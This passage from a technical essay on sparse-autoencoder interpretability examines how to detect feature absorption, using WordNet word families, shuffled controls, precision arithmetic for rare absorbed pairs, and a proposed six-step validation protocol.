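WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, supplies thousands of parent and child concepts that were chosen independently of SAEs. In *HiPACE*, Zhang and colleagues used it to test a theory of absorption, by which they mean the collapse of a parent and its children into a shared direction.

They assume that each child's direction is the parent's direction v plus a part of its own with length α. If k children are active together, an SAE can represent them with k child latents and no error, or with one parent latent that loses what distinguishes the children. With a fixed cost λ for each active latent, the two options cost

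children: λk

parent: λ + α²k

Using the parent gives a lower loss when λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1). If α² is 0.25, this threshold is 0.5 for two active children and about 0.31 for five. The theory therefore predicts more collapse in families whose members are more alike.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on public Top-k SAEs for Pythia-160M. For each WordNet family, they derived a direction from the model's activations and measured how much closer it was to the SAE's decoder direction for the parent than, on average, to those for the children. They chose the exact measure for each layer using 50 families, then applied it unchanged to new ones. The table shows the correlation between this gap and the predicted boundary, adjusted for family size. The theory predicts a negative correlation.

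| Layer | Original families | New families |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.681 | −0.605 (75 families) |
| 11 | −0.933 | −0.914 (41 families) |

Another control replaced each family's children with children from other families. None of the 500 shuffles gave a correlation as strong as the real one, so p = 0.002, the lowest value that 500 shuffles allow. A different measure at layer 11 failed this control (p = 0.108), so the control can reject a measure.

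This is good evidence that the correlation depends on real word families. Other explanations remain possible because the shuffled children did not match the real ones in word frequency, decoder length, depth in the hierarchy and spelling similarity at the same time. Zhang and colleagues had also registered a different measure in advance, the prompt-by-prompt score that family size distorted. The test required a correlation of −0.6 or lower, but the result was +0.41, so the original prediction failed. They froze the replacement measure before testing the new families, which guards against overfitting to the first 50.

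None of this validates a detector of main latents that fail to fire when their concept is present. Zhang and colleagues state that their theorem concerns whether the dictionary contains a latent aligned with the parent, and does not predict whether latents fail to fire on some instances of a concept. Absorption need not change the main latent's decoder direction, so this criterion might not distinguish an SAE whose "fruit" latent never fires on "apple" from one whose "fruit" latent always does.

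The interventions do not distinguish the two cases either. Adding the parent direction to the model's activations raised the score of the correct category by 0.0523 relative to the alternatives, the same amount as adding the child direction.

The shuffled families would still be a useful control for other detectors. A researcher could match latents to WordNet entries, then compare how often the detector flags a parent with its real children and how often it flags the same parent with equally common children from other families. Similar rates would mean the detector responds to something other than hierarchy. A higher rate for the real families would be encouraging but not conclusive, because harmless feature splitting also produces related latents that do not fire together.

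WordNet could also supply the hierarchy for scores that need one but don't need labels for individual inputs. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) propose several such scores for SAEs trained on images in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* Their activation implication score is the same quantity that Cao and colleagues call coverage. A low score would suggest absorption if the hierarchy comes from an outside source such as WordNet, but a hierarchy built from latents that fire together leaves out completely absorbed pairs, because their latents don't fire together.

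Grandien and colleagues also look for a "soft" form of absorption, in which a strong child gradually suppresses its parent. They measure the rank correlation between the parent's activation and its strongest child's. In the two-feature formulas, a partially absorbed main latent fires more weakly as the child gets stronger. But the correct correlation depends on how the two features' strengths vary in the model. It is zero if the strengths are independent, and positive if they rise together, as in SynthSAEBench. A low correlation is therefore easier to interpret on planted features than on a real model.

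### Judging the flagged pairs

The most obvious check is to look at what the detector flags. Its main difficulty is that absorbed pairs are probably rare. Suppose that 10,000 of the 134 million pairs in an SAE with 16,384 latents are absorbed. This number is only an assumption, and the true one could be much higher or lower. A detector with 99% recall would find 9,900 of them. If it also flagged 0.1% of the other pairs, it would raise about 134,000 false alarms, so its precision would be

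9,900 / (9,900 + 134,000) ≈ 7%

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Precision with 10,000 absorbed pairs | Precision with 1,000 absorbed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 134,000 | 7% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,400 | 42% | 7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,340 | 88% | 42% |
| 1 in a million | 134 | 99% | 88% |

A false-positive rate of 0.1% is nearly useless here, though it would be excellent in most settings. Combining several tests can lower the rate, but only if their false positives differ. Two tests that both respond to related concepts will share many of the same false positives.

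Precision also does not carry over from planted features to a real SAE. If a SynthSAEBench SAE learned the 4,096 most common features, it would have 3,968 direct parent-child pairs among 8.4 million pairs. If all 3,968 were absorbed, the same detector would have a precision of 32%. The detector would be no better than before, but absorbed pairs would be over six times as common. A report on a detector should therefore give its false-positive rate per pair as well as its precision.

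Judges can estimate precision by checking a random sample of flags instead of all of them. If they accept 14 of 200, precision is probably between 4% and 11%. But judges make mistakes, and when few flags are correct, even a small rate of wrong acceptances can inflate the estimate. If 14 of the 200 flags are correct, a judge who accepts all 14 and wrongly accepts 5% of the other 186 would accept about 23 and estimate precision at nearly 12% instead of 7%. Mixing in pairs that the detector did not flag, without telling the judges which are which, would show how often they accept anything that looks related.

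Ehrenborg and colleagues' unsuccessful experiment shows why it is important to inspect the unflagged pairs too. They found plausible cases of absorption at both the top and bottom of their ranking. If they had inspected only the high-ranking pairs, they might have taken those cases as a sign that the method worked.

Randomly sampling unflagged pairs is still not a practical way to measure recall. In the example, the detector misses 100 absorbed pairs among 134 million unflagged ones, or about one in 1.3 million, so judges would have to examine about four million pairs to find three misses. Researchers have to estimate recall from cases they already know, such as planted features or first letters, and these may be easier to detect than the cases that matter.

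Judges also see only the text, not what the model represents, and they rely on human concepts. They may reject a real case because they have no name for the parent feature. Zhang, Lin and colleagues cite an argument that models have concepts that human vocabulary has no words for. A language model judge would allow larger samples, but it learned its concepts from human text and may share these limitations.

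Flagging a pair makes a stronger test possible. Once a judge has named the suspected parent, a researcher can label examples of it, train a probe and write a prompt that requires it, then repeat both ablations from the latent 1085 experiment. If most of the effect disappears when the parent's component is removed, the model was using the parent's direction on an input where the main latent did not fire. The search remains unsupervised because the researcher uses labels only to confirm what it finds.

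### A test protocol

The following protocol combines these checks for an SAE with 16,384 latents. The sample sizes and pass marks are suggestions.

1. **Fix the detector in advance.** Tune it on half of the letters and on one set of planted features. Then freeze the thresholds, the definition of a flagged pair and the pass marks before running anything else. This prevents adjustment to the test data, but it cannot remove assumptions that the designer took from well-known examples such as latent 6510.

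2. **Measure error rates on planted features.** Start with an oracle without absorption, and add absorption at several degrees between partial and complete. Then train SAEs with several seeds on data that include children much stronger than their parents, imperfect hierarchies, and world B families. Report recall separately for common and rare features. A reasonable pass mark is one false alarm in 100,000 pairs, and with 8.4 million pairs per SAE, this would give about 84 false alarms, enough for a fairly precise estimate. The error rates apply only to the structures in the data.

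3. **Run the detector with the labels hidden.** Use the remaining letters, last letters, capitalisation and the ten concept families. Score the flags against both supervised metrics, and repeat the projection metric with random directions to see how much agreement chance would produce. This tests real activations, but only for concepts that people can label, and neither metric is a reliable standard. The false-positive rate from step 2 also cannot be checked closely here, because one false alarm in 100,000 would mean only about four among the first-letter pairs.

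4. **Compare real and shuffled word families.** Match the replacement children to the real ones in frequency, decoder length, depth and spelling. A higher flag rate for real families shows that the detector responds to hierarchy in meaning. It does not show that any main latent is wrongly silent.

5. **Have judges assess pairs without knowing their source.** Include 200 random flags, 100 pairs that just missed the threshold, 100 unrelated pairs with similar firing rates and decoder cosines, and some known cases from step 3. The known cases and the unrelated pairs measure the judges' own errors, which the researcher can use to correct the estimate of precision. The near misses show whether the threshold is badly placed, but absorbed pairs that the detector ranks very low will remain hidden.

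6. **Test the accepted pairs by intervention.** For each one, train a probe for the suspected parent without using the tokens on which the main latent was silent, and check that it recognises the parent on those tokens. Then run both ablations on a prompt that calls for the parent. Count the pair as confirmed only if the absorbing latent has a clear effect that mostly disappears when its parent component does. This works for concepts that a short prompt can elicit, which may exclude many kinds of deception.

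Some pairs will pass the judges in step 5 but show no effect in step 6. The model may not use the parent on those inputs, the prompt may be poor, or several latents may share the parent's direction. Counting these pairs as undecided would be more accurate than counting them as false alarms, because in a case like the two-worlds example we cannot tell from the activations whether the main latent should have fired.
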